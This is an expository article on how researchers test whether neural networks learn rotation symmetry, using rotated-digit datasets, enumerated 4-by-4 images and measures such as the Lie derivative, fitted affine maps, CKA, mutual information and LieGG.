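# Testing whether neural networks encode rotation and other symmetries with small controlled datasets

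## What it means for a network to encode a rotation

A symmetry is a transformation that leaves some property of an object unchanged. A handwritten 4 is still a 4 after someone turns the sheet by 30 degrees, and a molecule has the same energy whichever way it faces. But a neural network receives an image as a list of pixel values, and rotating the image changes that list greatly. Experiments are needed to find out whether a network learns to treat the two images as related, and in what form it stores the relation. Many researchers use small networks and artificial data for this, because they apply the transformation themselves and know exactly which inputs are transformed copies of which. Handwritten digits rotated by known angles are a common choice.

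The two main ways to handle a symmetry are to build it into the network's architecture, which guarantees that it holds, or to use data augmentation, adding transformed copies of the training examples with their labels kept or transformed to match. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, cite recent results in which ordinary networks trained on varied inputs outperform networks with built-in symmetry when both use the same amount of compute. Augmentation doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the symmetry, so researchers have to test whether it has.

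### One digit and its orbit

If x is an image of a 4 from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, then gx denotes that image after a rotation g. A set of transformations is a group, here called the symmetry group, if it meets the requirements that Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026) list in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*: combining two members gives another member (a turn by 30 degrees followed by one by 45 is a turn by 75), the bracketing of successive steps makes no difference, one member does nothing, and each member has an inverse that reverses it. All rotations of the plane form the group SO(2). The N rotations by multiples of 360/N degrees form the smaller group C_N, so C_4 consists of the quarter turns.

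The orbit of x is the set of all images that the group can produce from x. Under C_8, the orbit of the 4 is a set of eight images. Under SO(2), it is a closed loop, since a full turn leads back to the original image. A well-drawn 0 or 8 has a self-symmetry because it returns to its original image after only a half turn. Chiu, Sharp and Bloem-Reddy (2024), in *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry*, use the mathematical term "stabilizer" for the set of rotations that leave a given input unchanged.

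Now let f be a network, or the part of it up to some layer, so that f(x) is a list of numbers, the activations. The function f is invariant if

f(gx) = f(x)

for every image x and every rotation g. It is equivariant if

f(gx) = ρ(g) f(x),

where ρ(g) is a matrix that depends on the rotation and never on the image. These matrices must also combine as the rotations do, ρ(g₁g₂) = ρ(g₁)ρ(g₂). Invariance is the special case in which every ρ(g) is the identity matrix.

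Suppose a layer outputs cos θ and sin θ for a digit turned by θ. Turning the digit by a further α changes these numbers to cos(θ + α) and sin(θ + α), and the matrix with rows (cos α, −sin α) and (sin α, cos α) makes this change for every θ. For any whole number m, the pair cos mθ and sin mθ behaves the same way, except that its matrix rotates by mα. For rotations about a fixed axis, Lippmann and Hamprecht build the matrices of much larger representations from blocks of this kind.

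All these matrices come from a single matrix L, called the generator, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Rotation by a very small angle ε is nearly I + εL, where I is the identity. The matrix exponential exp(αL) gives the rotation by any angle α, so recovering the generator recovers the whole continuous group. On an image, the generator is a vector field that moves each point at right angles to the line joining it to the centre, and faster the farther out it is. *Learning Lie Group Symmetry Transformations with Neural Networks* (2023) treats the unknown generator as a list of coefficients. Training on rotated MNIST brought them to the correct values, with two equal in size and opposite in sign and the rest zero.

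Ordinary layers are not automatically equivariant. Lippmann and Hamprecht give a counterexample with ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU leaves the vector (1, 1) unchanged. A half turn maps (1, 1) to (−1, −1), which ReLU maps to (0, 0). No matrix maps (0, 0) back to (1, 1), so no reversible linear rule connects the two outputs.

### Five claims in one phrase

"The network has learned rotation" can mean at least five things, and each calls for its own evidence.

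| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The output is invariant | The same output for a digit at every angle, on digits outside the training set |
| A probe can read the angle | A simple model predicts the angle of new digits from frozen activations, and does better than on an untrained network |
| A hidden layer transforms by a fixed rule | One rule per rotation, fitted on some digits, predicts the activations of other digits after the same rotation |
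| The activations form a ring ordered by angle | Neighbouring angles give neighbouring activations, and the loop closes after a full turn |
| The network uses that structure | Someone changes the activations on purpose and the output changes as predicted |

Invariance of the output is the easiest of these to see fail. In *Efficient Rotation Invariance in Deep Neural Networks through Artificial Mental Rotation* (2023), a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, labels 99.6% of upright MNIST digits correctly but only 48% of rotated ones. The same architecture reaches 97.8% after training on rotated images. Accuracy can miss some failures, because a classifier can give the right label at every angle while its confidence changes. Chiu and colleagues therefore tested the predicted probabilities. They trained two copies of LeNet, a small digit classifier, one with rotated training images and one without.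 After every three passes through the training data, they drew 100 rotated test images and tested the hypothesis that further random rotation makes no difference, repeating this 1,000 times. From the 30th pass on, the test rejected this hypothesis about 5% of the time for the network trained on rotated images, matching the false-alarm rate they had set. For the other network, the rejection rate did not clearly settle. Samples of 100 images thus revealed no departure from invariance in the first network, though a small one could remain.

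The result also concerns the kind of images the network trained on. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (Perin and Deny, 2024) cites earlier work in which networks trained with data augmentation may lose their equivariance outside the training distribution. It also cites newer theory in which an ensemble of networks trained on perfectly augmented data, taken as a whole, remains equivariant there too.

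A perfectly invariant layer contains no information about the angle. If f(gx) = f(x) for every rotation g, the 4 produces the same activation at all 360 one-degree steps, so a probe (a simple model trained to read a quantity, such as the angle, from frozen activations) cannot recover the angle. *Unsupervised Learning of Group Invariant and Equivariant Representations* (2022) compares two autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. In a two-dimensional map of the codes, the rotation-invariant autoencoder has a distinct cluster for each digit class regardless of orientation, while the ordinary one splits a class into several clusters by orientation. *Rotational Rectification Network* (2017) instead trains a network to estimate the angle of rotated MNIST digits. The images whose activations are most similar to those of a query image share its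 angle but not necessarily its label. A single network can show both patterns if an early layer keeps the angle and a late one discards it.

Probing for an angle is harder because angles wrap around, so 359 degrees and 1 degree are neighbours. Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, fitted several kinds of output to sixteen pretrained image networks. The median error across the sixteen was 15.42 degrees when the output was a single number for the angle, and 2.55 degrees when it was a cosine and a sine. These networks were fully trained rather than probed, but a badly coded target can also make a probe miss an angle that is readable from the network.

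A successful probe proves rather little, because the raw pixels already carry the angle. If f is the identity, f(x) = x, then f(gx) = gx, and the fixed rule is the rotation of images itself. This is exact for quarter turns. In the notation of *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert, 2023), a quarter turn of an image n pixels wide takes position (i, j) to (j, n − 1 − i), which for MNIST only reorders 784 numbers. The orbit of the 4 is also a closed loop in the space of pixel values, with neighbouring angles next to each other. Since the raw pixels already have the readable angle, the fixed rule and the ring, finding these properties in the first layer of a trained network does not show that training contributed to them.

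A second weakness of the claim about a fixed rule is that almost any layer is equivariant if the rule can be anything. If a layer never sends two different images to the same activations, one can always define a rule that recovers the image from the activations, turns it, and runs the layer again. The claim is meaningful only if the rule is restricted, for instance to a matrix, and if a matrix fitted on some digits must also work on others. The rule may also differ from what one expects. The Sobel filter measures how brightness changes from left to right, so a half turn of the image flips the sign of its output. Schlesinger and colleagues point out that a measure that assumes the output only turns with the image would give a large error for this filter, even though the rule is regular.

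Some measures do not require specifying the rule. They compute a representational similarity matrix (RSM), the table of pairwise similarities between a network's activations for a set of inputs, for the upright images and again for the turned ones, then compare the two. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores their agreement from 0 to 1. Schlesinger and colleagues prove that a score below 1 rules out exact equivariance under any rule that preserves lengths and angles. A score of 1 is consistent with equivariance but does not show that the layer follows a particular rule.

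Activations can follow a fixed matrix rule without forming a ring ordered by angle. For example, a layer that holds only cos 3θ and sin 3θ obeys a matrix rule exactly, but its activations at 0, 120 and 240 degrees are identical. Activations can also lie on a circle in the right order without following any matrix rule. If they crowd together near the upright pose, a 30-degree turn moves the point a long way at some starting angles and hardly at all at others. Papers tend to print pictures of tidy rings, which show the order of the points but not whether they follow a matrix rule.

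A network can also contain a ring that its output does not depend on. Suppose a classifier's last hidden layer holds the digit's class in ten numbers and cos θ and sin θ in two more, but the output weights on those two are zero. The angle is readable, the layer follows a matrix rule, the ring is perfect and the output is invariant, yet erasing the ring would change no predictions. Only an intervention can reveal this. The experimenter changes an internal activation and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. If an autoencoder uses a ring to represent orientation when it reconstructs images, moving the activation a quarter of the way round should turn the output image by 90 degrees, whereas the same change would not affect the classifier's output.

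### How researchers build rotated digits

Larochelle, Erhan and colleagues (2007) built the mnist-rot benchmark in *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Architectures on Problems with Many Factors*. They picked digits from MNIST, rotated each by an angle drawn uniformly between 0 and 2π, and kept the label, which gave 10,000 images for training, 2,000 for validation and 50,000 for testing. They wanted problems that were harder than upright digits but still had known factors of variation. Earlier methods needed an expert to specify each invariance by hand, and they hoped learning procedures would discover it instead. The dataset is a limited test of whether a network represents rotation, because the network only has to identify the digit. The procedure also draws just one angle per picked image, so the data do not supply any digit's orbit, the full set of its rotated versions.

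*Oriented Response Networks* (2017) uses the name "MNIST-rot" for a different dataset, made by randomly rotating every image in MNIST. Error rates published under that name may therefore come from different data, so it is worth checking which angles and images a paper used.

Later designs rotate images by fixed angles. Perin and Deny make N copies of every MNIST digit at multiples of 360/N degrees, so the data contain each digit's full C_N orbit. They can leave one orientation of one class out of training and test only on those images. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) instead uses a single character from a Japanese counterpart of MNIST, rotated through the full circle in two-degree steps, which gives 180 versions.

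Quarter turns are special because they only rearrange pixels and lose no information, which is why Schlesinger and colleagues concentrate on C_4. But even for quarter turns, whether a network is exactly invariant can depend on the size of the image. Edixhoven and colleagues trained a small network, supposedly built to be invariant to quarter turns, to tell an image from its own quarter turn, which should be impossible for an invariant network. It succeeded with an image of 32 by 32 pixels but not with one of 33 by 33. The network processes the image in windows three pixels wide that advance two pixels at a time, and these cover the image evenly only if the width minus three is divisible by two. By the same arithmetic, a 28-pixel-wide MNIST digit suits windows two pixels wide at that step, but not windows three pixels wide.

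In all these datasets, the experimenter knows the group, the angle of every image and which images share an orbit, and can therefore check whether a claimed discovery is correct. For example, the correct coefficients of the rotation generator mentioned above were available before training began. With ordinary photographs, nobody can say how many degrees a given dog is from upright. However, this information covers only the input and doesn't specify how the hidden layers should change when the digit rotates.

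### Traps in the data

Rotating an image by anything other than a multiple of 90 degrees means computing new pixel values from old ones and filling or cutting the corners. Edixhoven and colleagues found that the corners make a rotated image distinctive, so they set everything outside the largest inscribed circle to zero in both training and testing. They also chose bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of neighbouring pixels, because copying the nearest pixel affected performance. Averaging slightly blurs the strokes, however. In a set with eight angles, it blurs the four diagonal poses while the other four remain exact copies, so a network could in principle tell the two groups apart by sharpness alone. Interpolation also affects measurements of equivariance. According to *A Probabilistic Approach to Learning the Degree of Equivariance in Steerable CNNs* (2024), even models built to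 be fully invariant can show a non-zero error for this reason, and the paper reports errors as differences from the errors of those models.

Woehrer measured how far such a trace can mislead, though with photographs. JPEG files divide an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and when software rotates the photograph, the faint grid turns with it. He showed one of his angle estimators patches of pure noise, which have no up or down. Since the grid looks the same after a quarter turn, it can reveal the angle only up to multiples of 90 degrees. If those multiples are ignored, 11.1% of random guesses fall within 5 degrees of the true angle. The model scored 12.9% on noise without a grid and 96.1% on the most strongly compressed noise. Woehrer then suppressed the natural grid in test photographs and added a new one, rotated 20 degrees from the content. The two models he tested followed the false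 grid in 97% of the images, and still picked the right quadrant in about 90%. They had been using the picture to estimate the coarse orientation and the JPEG grid to estimate the fine angle. This test follows the same logic as an intervention, except that it changes the input instead of the activations.

The blur and the corners are a concern in MNIST, but the JPEG grid is not, because MNIST stores plain pixel values. One control is to rotate physical prints instead of using software. The 2023 work on artificial mental rotation did this to test a module that estimates an image's angle and turns it back before classification. The researchers printed seven photographs, turned the prints by hand in steps of 30 degrees and photographed them again, which gave 84 pictures. The plain classifier got 57% of these right, and the one with the module got 96%. Seven prints is a small sample, but a gain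 of that size would be hard to explain if the module had learned only the traces of the software.

*Learning Lie Group Symmetry Transformations with Neural Networks* notes in a footnote that a 9 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 6. Perin and Deny define the symmetries of a dataset as the transformations that leave the class of each object unchanged, so by their definition rotation through the full circle is not strictly a symmetry of the ten digits. A classifier that confuses rotated 6s with rotated 9s may still have handled rotation well. Chiu and colleagues ran their test with all ten digits and again without the 9s, and the augmented network's result was near 5% both times.

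If an image has rotational symmetry, its angle can't be fully recovered from it. Suppose a half turn h leaves a 0 unchanged. Then f(x) = f(hx) = ρ(h)f(x) for an equivariant layer f, and the layer gives the 0 the same activations at 10 degrees and at 190. No probe can separate the two angles, so an error averaged over all digits will include these unavoidable errors as well as genuine failures. Symmetry also affects the shape of learned rings, but it isn't the only factor. In *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (2026), the codes of 0, 1 and 8 go around the ring twice in one full turn of the image, but so do the codes of 3, which has no half-turn symmetry.

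Images of the same handwritten digit already differ by small transformations, such as slant, that come from the writer's style. The labeled angle includes only the rotation that the experimenter added. For example, a 1 that leans 15 degrees to the right and is then rotated 15 degrees to the left stands upright but is labeled "15 degrees". Some of a probe's error on new digits will come from this unrecorded slant, and a better network can't remove that error.

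### Basic controls

Raw pixels are equivariant and carry the angle, so the first comparison to make is with an untrained network of the same architecture and random weights. Edixhoven and colleagues tracked the equivariance error of a rotation-equivariant ResNet-18 while it trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the network's last stage, the error finished higher than at random initialization, so training had made that part less equivariant, which the final value alone would not have shown. A comparison with the raw input serves a similar purpose. Krippendorf and Syvaeri (2020), in *Detecting Symmetries with Neural Networks*, trained a network on the values of a formula with a known continuous symmetry. They found that a hidden layer grouped symmetry-related points together, and checked that the raw inputs showed no such grouping.

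Shuffling the angles, or the pairing between upright and turned images, breaks the relation and leaves everything else unchanged. For a score such as CKA, shuffling shows the level expected by chance, and Schlesinger and colleagues use shuffled pairs in this way. For a statistical test, shuffling checks that the test rejects a symmetry when it is broken. If the test rarely did so, a failure to reject would be weak evidence for the symmetry. Chiu and colleagues ran their test on simulated particle collisions in which the laws of physics imply a rotational symmetry. It rejected the symmetry in at most 0.5% of runs, and in more than 80% once they had shuffled which particles belonged together.

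Testing a probe on held-out digits keeps it from succeeding by memorising images. A 4 rotated by 40 degrees looks nearly the same as that 4 rotated by 42, so if a random split puts one in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe can succeed by recognising the strokes. All rotations of an original image therefore have to go in the same set. A stricter test holds out an entire class, for example by training the probe on 2s, 3s and 4s and measuring how well it predicts the angle of a 7. A probe that is wrong by the same number of degrees on every 7 has still found a shared code for rotation. It has missed only which orientation of a 7 counts as zero degrees, which the other digits don't determine.

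## Checking the measures on images few enough to enumerate

When a network gets a low score for equivariance, either the network lacks the symmetry or the measure has failed to detect it. To distinguish these cases, Schlesinger and colleagues tried several measures on images of 4 by 4 pixels in which every pixel is −1 or 1. Only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such images exist, so they ran all of them through two simple filters whose symmetries follow from their weights. The probabilities they computed therefore have no sampling error.

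### Two filters with known answers

The Laplacian filter compares each pixel with its neighbours and gives every side the same weight. A quarter turn of the image moves the neighbours around but leaves their sum unchanged, so filtering the turned image gives the same result as turning the filtered one. In symbols, f(gx) = g f(x) for every g in C_4.

The Sobel filter responds only to changes from left to right, so away from the borders it outputs zero both for an image that is bright throughout and for one with a bright top half and a dark bottom half. After a quarter turn, the first image still produces zero, but the second has a bright side and a dark side and produces a strong response. Because the outputs are identical before the turn and different after it, no rule can predict the filter's output after a quarter turn from its output before. For a half turn h, the sign flip described earlier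 gives an exact rule, f(hx) = −h f(x).

A good measure should therefore pass the Laplacian at 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the Sobel filter only at 180.

### Measures that assume the rule

The simplest measure is the equivariance error,

‖f(gx) − ρ(g)f(x)‖²,

the squared distance between the output for the turned image and the output that an assumed rule ρ(g) predicts. It works well if the tester knows the rule. Suppose the tester assumes that the output simply turns with the image. The Laplacian then has an error of zero. For the Sobel filter at a half turn, the difference is −h f(x) − h f(x), so the error is 4‖f(x)‖². Two unrelated outputs of the same size would give about 2‖f(x)‖² on average. The measure thus rates an exact rule as worse than no relation at all.

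The choice of distance matters too. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) argues against cosine similarity for intermediate layers and uses correlation instead. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the cosine between two sets of them can't be either, even if they are unrelated. Correlation avoids this by subtracting the averages first.

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, replaced the finite turn with an infinitesimal one. Their procedure turns the image by a small angle θ, runs the network and turns the output back by θ. For an equivariant network, the result doesn't depend on θ, so its derivative at θ = 0,

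d/dθ [ρ(θ)⁻¹ f(θx)],

should be zero. The local equivariance error is the squared size of this derivative, divided by the number of outputs and averaged over images. Software that differentiates programs automatically can compute it, so nobody has to choose a step size. The derivative also obeys the chain rule, which lets the tester split a network's total error into one contribution from each layer. If the derivative vanishes for every input, the network is equivariant to all rotations, but Gruver and colleagues caution that in practice the measure is only a proxy for equivariance to large turns. It is also the wrong tool for a network that is equivariant only to quarter turns, since C_4 contains no small rotations.

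This method also requires an assumption about how outputs change when the image rotates. The published code rotates image-like outputs back and leaves all others alone, which amounts to assuming that the former only rotate with the image and the latter are invariant. Both assumptions fail for steerable networks, which have rotation built into their architecture. For example, a layer might have one channel for vertical edges and another for horizontal edges. When the image makes a quarter turn, both edge maps rotate with it, but they also switch channels because vertical edges become horizontal and horizontal edges become vertical. Rotating the maps back without switching the channels gives a large error even though the layer is exactly equivariant.

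On the enumerated images, Schlesinger and colleagues tested the Lie-derivative measure under the assumption that the features do not change when the image turns. The Laplacian had an error of 1.49 and the Sobel filter 1.40, where zero is perfect. Shuffled pairs of outputs scored 1.41, or about √2, the typical distance between unrelated vectors of length 1, so the measure detected no symmetry in either filter. The test is somewhat harsh, because the Laplacian's output turns with the image, and its error would have been zero if the test had assumed that.

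The same assumption made the measure fail on networks that take sets of points as input. A provably rotation-equivariant network got the worst error, 0.9999, while an untrained network got the best, 0.25. The untrained network's output was nearly constant, so a small rotation of the input barely changed it, and this looked like symmetry. LieGG, a method that recovers generators from a trained network, ranked the networks correctly. However, it assumes that the output is invariant, so it failed to detect the symmetry of a model whose output rotates.

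### Fitting the rule from examples

If the rule is unknown, one can estimate it. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, looked for a matrix A and a vector b such that

f(gx) ≈ A f(x) + b

for all images. They fitted these on some images and measured the remaining error on others. They kept the map simple because, as noted earlier, the existence of an unrestricted one proves little.

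The map is hard to fit because it has so many coefficients. Lenc and Vedaldi began with a hand-designed image description that counts edge directions in small cells. Even for an array of 5 by 5 cells, the matrix had about a million entries, and they had only 1,000 training images, so ordinary least squares overfitted badly. They got the best results by allowing each output to depend on only five inputs, which left 0.2% of the entries non-zero. For a half turn, the correct map just reorders the features, and the sparse method recovered it exactly, whereas least squares did not. A large error from a fitted map may therefore reflect a poor fitting method.

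They then applied the method to AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. They rotated each image by 90 degrees, computed the activations up to some layer, applied the fitted map to compensate for the rotation, and let the remaining layers classify the result. AlexNet mislabelled 43% of upright images and 75% of rotated ones. With a map after the first convolutional layer, the error on rotated images fell to 44%, and with a map after the fifth it fell to 53%. The maps brought almost no improvement for left–right flips, to which AlexNet was already nearly invariant, so extra fitting alone doesn't explain the gain on rotated images.

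This test is more informative than the distance between activations because it checks whether the map preserves what later layers use. The two measures can rank maps differently. For images flipped upside down, maps fitted to match the activations of the deeper layers had a smaller activation error, but maps fitted to restore the classification gave far fewer wrong labels.

*Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) lists three drawbacks of the method: it handles only affine maps (a matrix plus a shift), it needs an optimisation for each case, and its results are hard to interpret. A more recent approach, *Equivariance by Contrast* (2025), trains the encoder and the rule together. It infers a matrix from pairs of samples before and after the same unknown transformation, then applies that matrix to a new sample. Under the assumptions of its main theorem, these matrices match the true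 ones up to a change of coordinates. Because the approach trains a new equivariant representation, it can't be used to test whether an existing network has one.

### Measures that need no rule

Normalized mutual information only asks whether the outputs for the original and the turned images determine each other. Write Y for the output on a randomly chosen image and Y′ for the output on the same image after the turn. The entropy H(Y) is the average number of bits needed to identify Y, and H(Y | Y′) is the number still needed by someone who already knows Y′. The mutual information I is the difference between the two, and the score is

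NMI = 2I / (H(Y) + H(Y′)).

It is 0 if the outputs are independent and 1 if each can be worked out exactly from the other.

Before computing the scores, Schlesinger and colleagues reduced each output value to one of two levels, depending on whether it was above or below a shared median. They then summed the results within each quadrant of the image, which left four numbers. A quarter turn moves the quadrants around without changing their sums, so this step preserves the symmetry. With the outputs simplified this way, the scores agree with the reasoning above.

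| Rotation | Sobel | Laplacian |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.195 | 1 |
| 180° | 1 | 1 |
| 270° | 0.195 | 1 |

For a 90-degree rotation, the Sobel output before the rotation provides about 1.27 of the 6.49 bits needed to identify the output after it. For a 180-degree rotation, it provides all of them, even though the sign flip was not specified in the measure.

Mutual information requires the probability of every possible output, which is out of reach for a layer with hundreds of continuous activations. For real networks, Schlesinger and colleagues use CKA, which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) applied to comparisons between layers and between networks. In the linear version, the entries of the RSM, here called K, are dot products of activations. The tester subtracts the row and column averages, so that a constant added to all activations makes no difference, and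 does the same for the turned images to get K′. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables, each read as one long vector:

CKA = ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖).

Small samples inflate this number. With only two images, the centred table has the same form for any network, so the formula gives 1. Schlesinger and colleagues therefore use a corrected estimator, described in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), which leaves out each image's similarity to itself. It also works on small batches, so the activations for a whole dataset do not have to fit in memory.

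In *SEIS*, Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) proposed two scores that separate equivariance from invariance. They treat each position in a feature map as a variable and each combination of image and channel as an observation. After discarding directions with little variance, they look for pairs of weighted sums of positions, one from the original maps and one from the transformed maps, that correlate as strongly as possible. The equivariance score is the average correlation across these pairs. The invariance score also requires the weights in each pair to match, which indicates that the information has stayed in the same place.

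As a check, Lin and colleagues directly transformed the activations of a convolutional layer on MNIST. Both scores were close to 1 for unchanged activations and close to 0 for random data. For rotations, shifts and changes of scale, the equivariance score stayed above 0.85 while the invariance score dropped sharply. This check only moved features between positions, whereas in steerable networks rotation also mixes channels. Schlesinger and colleagues found that the equivariance score fails for these networks, because it indicates that information is lost even though the network follows an exact rule. Lin and colleagues also note that the scores capture only linear relations and suit networks whose features lie on a spatial grid.

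### How the measures without a rule fail

Schlesinger and colleagues randomly relabeled the Laplacian's simplified outputs, giving each distinct output a new, arbitrary code. This loses no information, so mutual information stayed at its maximum. CKA fell close to its chance level because it depends on which outputs resemble each other, and the new codes destroy those resemblances. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the claim being tested. The symmetry survives in the sense that one output still determines the other. But the next layer of a network computes weighted sums and could do little with such a code, so CKA's low score is not a problem for a tester looking for a matrix rule.

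Linear CKA can be close to zero even when a layer follows a matrix rule exactly, if the layer stretches some directions. Suppose a layer stores cos θ and 10 sin θ for a digit at angle θ. A matrix describes exactly how every rotation changes these two numbers. Yet for digits spread evenly around the circle, the linear CKA between the activations before and after a quarter turn is only 200/10,001, or about 0.02. The larger coordinate dominates both sets of activations, but it is proportional to sin θ before the turn and cos θ after it. A change of coordinates can always remove such stretching, but a trained network may not use those coordinates. Schlesinger and colleagues assume that networks trained with augmentation come close to them. SVCCA, a related score, is unaffected by any reversible linear change and gave 1.0 on a stretched version of the Laplacian's output, but it is biased upward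 when a layer has nearly as many activations as there are test images.

Squared values cause problems for most of the measures. Suppose a layer computes v₁² and v₂², and a transformation rotates the vector (v₁, v₂) by 45 degrees. The first value becomes (v₁ − v₂)²/2, which contains the product v₁v₂. The two squares don't determine that product, so no matrix acting on them can produce it. Schlesinger and colleagues built a readout of the Laplacian's output that combines linear and squared terms without losing information. The table shows its scores, the scores after they shuffled the pairs, and how many times better the Laplacian did than the Sobel filter with the same readout.

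| Measure | Perfect score | Laplacian with squares | Shuffled pairs | Advantage over Sobel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie-derivative measure, assuming no change | 0 | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.02 times |
| Error of a fitted affine map | 0 | about 0.7 | 1.00 | 1.55 times |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.74 | 0.003 | 104 times |
| Mutual information | 7.32 bits | 7.32 bits | 0.81 bits | 5.8 times |

The fitted map still ranks the two filters correctly, but someone who saw only its error of 0.7 would probably conclude that the layer had no symmetry. That would be right in the sense that no matrix rule exists. The CKA score of 0.74 is also well short of 1, and it looks high only in comparison with shuffled pairs and the Sobel filter.

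Mutual information fails for a different reason. If every image produces a different output, each output determines its partner under any pairing, including a random one. Schlesinger and colleagues demonstrated this by making the outputs finer. With the quadrant sums, the Laplacian has 486 distinct outputs, and shuffled pairs have 0.82 bits of mutual information. At the full 16-bit resolution, it has 45,707 distinct outputs, and shuffled pairs have 14.37 bits. For the raw, unfiltered images, true and shuffled pairs both reach the maximum of 16 bits. A perfect score is therefore not evidence of symmetry when outputs are this fine-grained, and the continuous activations of a real network are at least as fine-grained.

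CKA can also miss equivariance errors. When a network shrinks a feature map by keeping only every second value, fine detail can turn into false coarse patterns, which is called aliasing. Schlesinger and colleagues measured this effect on 256 MNIST images rotated by 114.6 degrees, using a steerable layer where they knew how the features should transform. Shrinking the map raised the equivariance error from 0.134 to 0.217, and blurring before shrinking brought it back to 0.153. CKA was about 0.999 in all three cases, because the errors were spread over many features and barely changed the pairwise similarities. Gruver and colleagues designed the Lie derivative measure with aliasing in mind, so it can be the better choice when the transformation rule for the features is certain.

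### What a score of 1 proves

If a layer is equivariant, then f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x). Every rotation has an inverse, so ρ(g) has one too, and each of the two outputs determines the other. Both conditional entropies are then zero, and the normalized mutual information is 1. If ρ(g) also preserves lengths and angles, the dot product of ρ(g)f(x) and ρ(g)f(x′) equals that of f(x) and f(x′) for every pair of images. The two tables of dot products are then identical, and CKA is 1. A normalized mutual information below 1 therefore rules out any reversible rule, whereas a CKA below 1 rules out only length-preserving ones.

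Mutual information can be perfect at every rotation even when no matrix maps a layer's output for each image to its output for the turned image. For example, suppose a layer gives each of the 65,536 images its own arbitrary serial number. An image's number determines the number of its turned copy, but no single matrix converts one to the other for all images. Because the set contains every turned copy of every image, a perfect score at all quarter turns guarantees that each turn has a reversible rule for converting the layer's outputs. These rules combine as the rotations do, but they may be too complicated to be of interest.

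CKA can be 1 even when a layer has no fixed rule for rotation. For example, a layer might store each upright digit as a point in the plane, with its position depending on the handwriting. Turning the digit by 30 degrees moves the point 50 degrees around the origin, but turning it by another 30 moves the point only 10 more, so the effect of a 30-degree turn depends on the digit's starting angle. CKA between the upright digits and the same digits at any one angle is still 1, because a single rotation of the plane relates the two sets of points. A tester can expose the problem by starting the digits at random angles, or by checking how the rules for different turns combine, which CKA between upright and turned images never does. *Algebraic Priors for Approximately Equivariant Networks* (2025) uses such a condition in training, through a penalty that pushes the matrix for a quarter turn, applied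 four times in a row, towards the identity.

Almost no trained network scores exactly 1, so a strict test would reject nearly all of them. Some of the shortfall comes from the rotation itself. Schlesinger and colleagues applied CKA directly to raw MNIST pixels and found no shortfall at quarter turns and a shortfall of about 0.0001 at the other angles they tested. They also tested a layer built to be equivariant to sixteen rotations. At those of the sixteen that aren't quarter turns, its shortfall was about three times that of raw pixels, and it vanished on finer pixel grids. At angles between the sixteen, the shortfall rose as high as 0.04. For a layer with no built-in rotation equivariance, it reached 0.51. A tester can therefore use the size of the shortfall to compare networks of the same design, provided that raw pixels and shuffled pairs mark the two ends of the scale.

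### Networks trained with and without rotated images

Schlesinger and colleagues made this comparison on six kinds of task. Two were recognising images and colouring greyscale images. The other four were predicting fluid flow and mechanical stress, each on grids and on sets of points. The networks included convolutional networks, vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches) and plain perceptrons, and none had built-in rotation symmetry. They trained every combination from ten random starts, with and without rotated training data, and computed CKA in the final layer. For testing, they rotated grids by quarter turns and points by sixteen evenly spaced angles.

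Augmentation raised the score on every task except colouring. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that colouring depends more on texture than on position, but they did not test this.

Lin and colleagues found a similar effect with their own scores. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and tested it with rotations of up to 15 degrees combined with slight shifts and changes of scale. In the deeper layers, the equivariance score was about 0.62 with augmentation and 0.45 without. In the deepest layer, the invariance score was 0.41 with augmentation and 0.28 without. Augmentation made the features more stable and preserved more of the information that a linear map can recover.

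CKA cannot distinguish an invariant layer from an equivariant one, because both can score 1. In the final layer of a classifier, CKA can also be high because of accurate classification. If a network sorts both upright and turned images into the right classes, images of the same class will have similar activations in both sets, and the two tables will agree for that reason alone. Part of the gain in CKA on the recognition tasks may therefore only reflect that augmented networks classify turned images more accurately. Computing CKA separately within each class would remove this effect and show whether the layer also treats individual images consistently.

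## Recovering the rotation from a trained digit classifier

All of these measures test a transformation that the experimenter has chosen in advance. *LieGG* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2022) instead solves for the generators of the transformations that leave a trained network's output unchanged.

### From invariance to linear equations

Let F be a network that outputs a single number, and let h be a generator, so that exp(th) is a transformation in its group for every number t (the angle, for rotations). If F is invariant, F(exp(th)x) equals F(x) for every t, and its derivative with respect to t is zero. At t = 0, the chain rule gives

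∇F(x)ᵀ h x = 0.

Here hx is the direction in which the input starts to move, and the gradient ∇F(x) lists how strongly the output responds to each input value. Conversely, if the equation holds at every point on an orbit, the output is constant on that orbit, because the derivative at any later t is the same expression evaluated at the transformed input.

The network and the data determine everything in the equation except h, and the equation is linear in the entries of h. An input with n values therefore gives one linear equation in n² unknowns. Moskalev and colleagues stack these equations, one row per input, into what they call the network polarization matrix, ℰ. Finding a generator then means solving ℰh = 0, with h written out as one long list.

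No trained network satisfies all the equations exactly, so the method uses the singular value decomposition of ℰ. This gives a set of perpendicular, unit-length candidates for h, each with a singular value. The singular value is the length of ℰh, which measures how badly the candidate violates the equations. The candidates with the smallest singular values are the best estimates of the generators.

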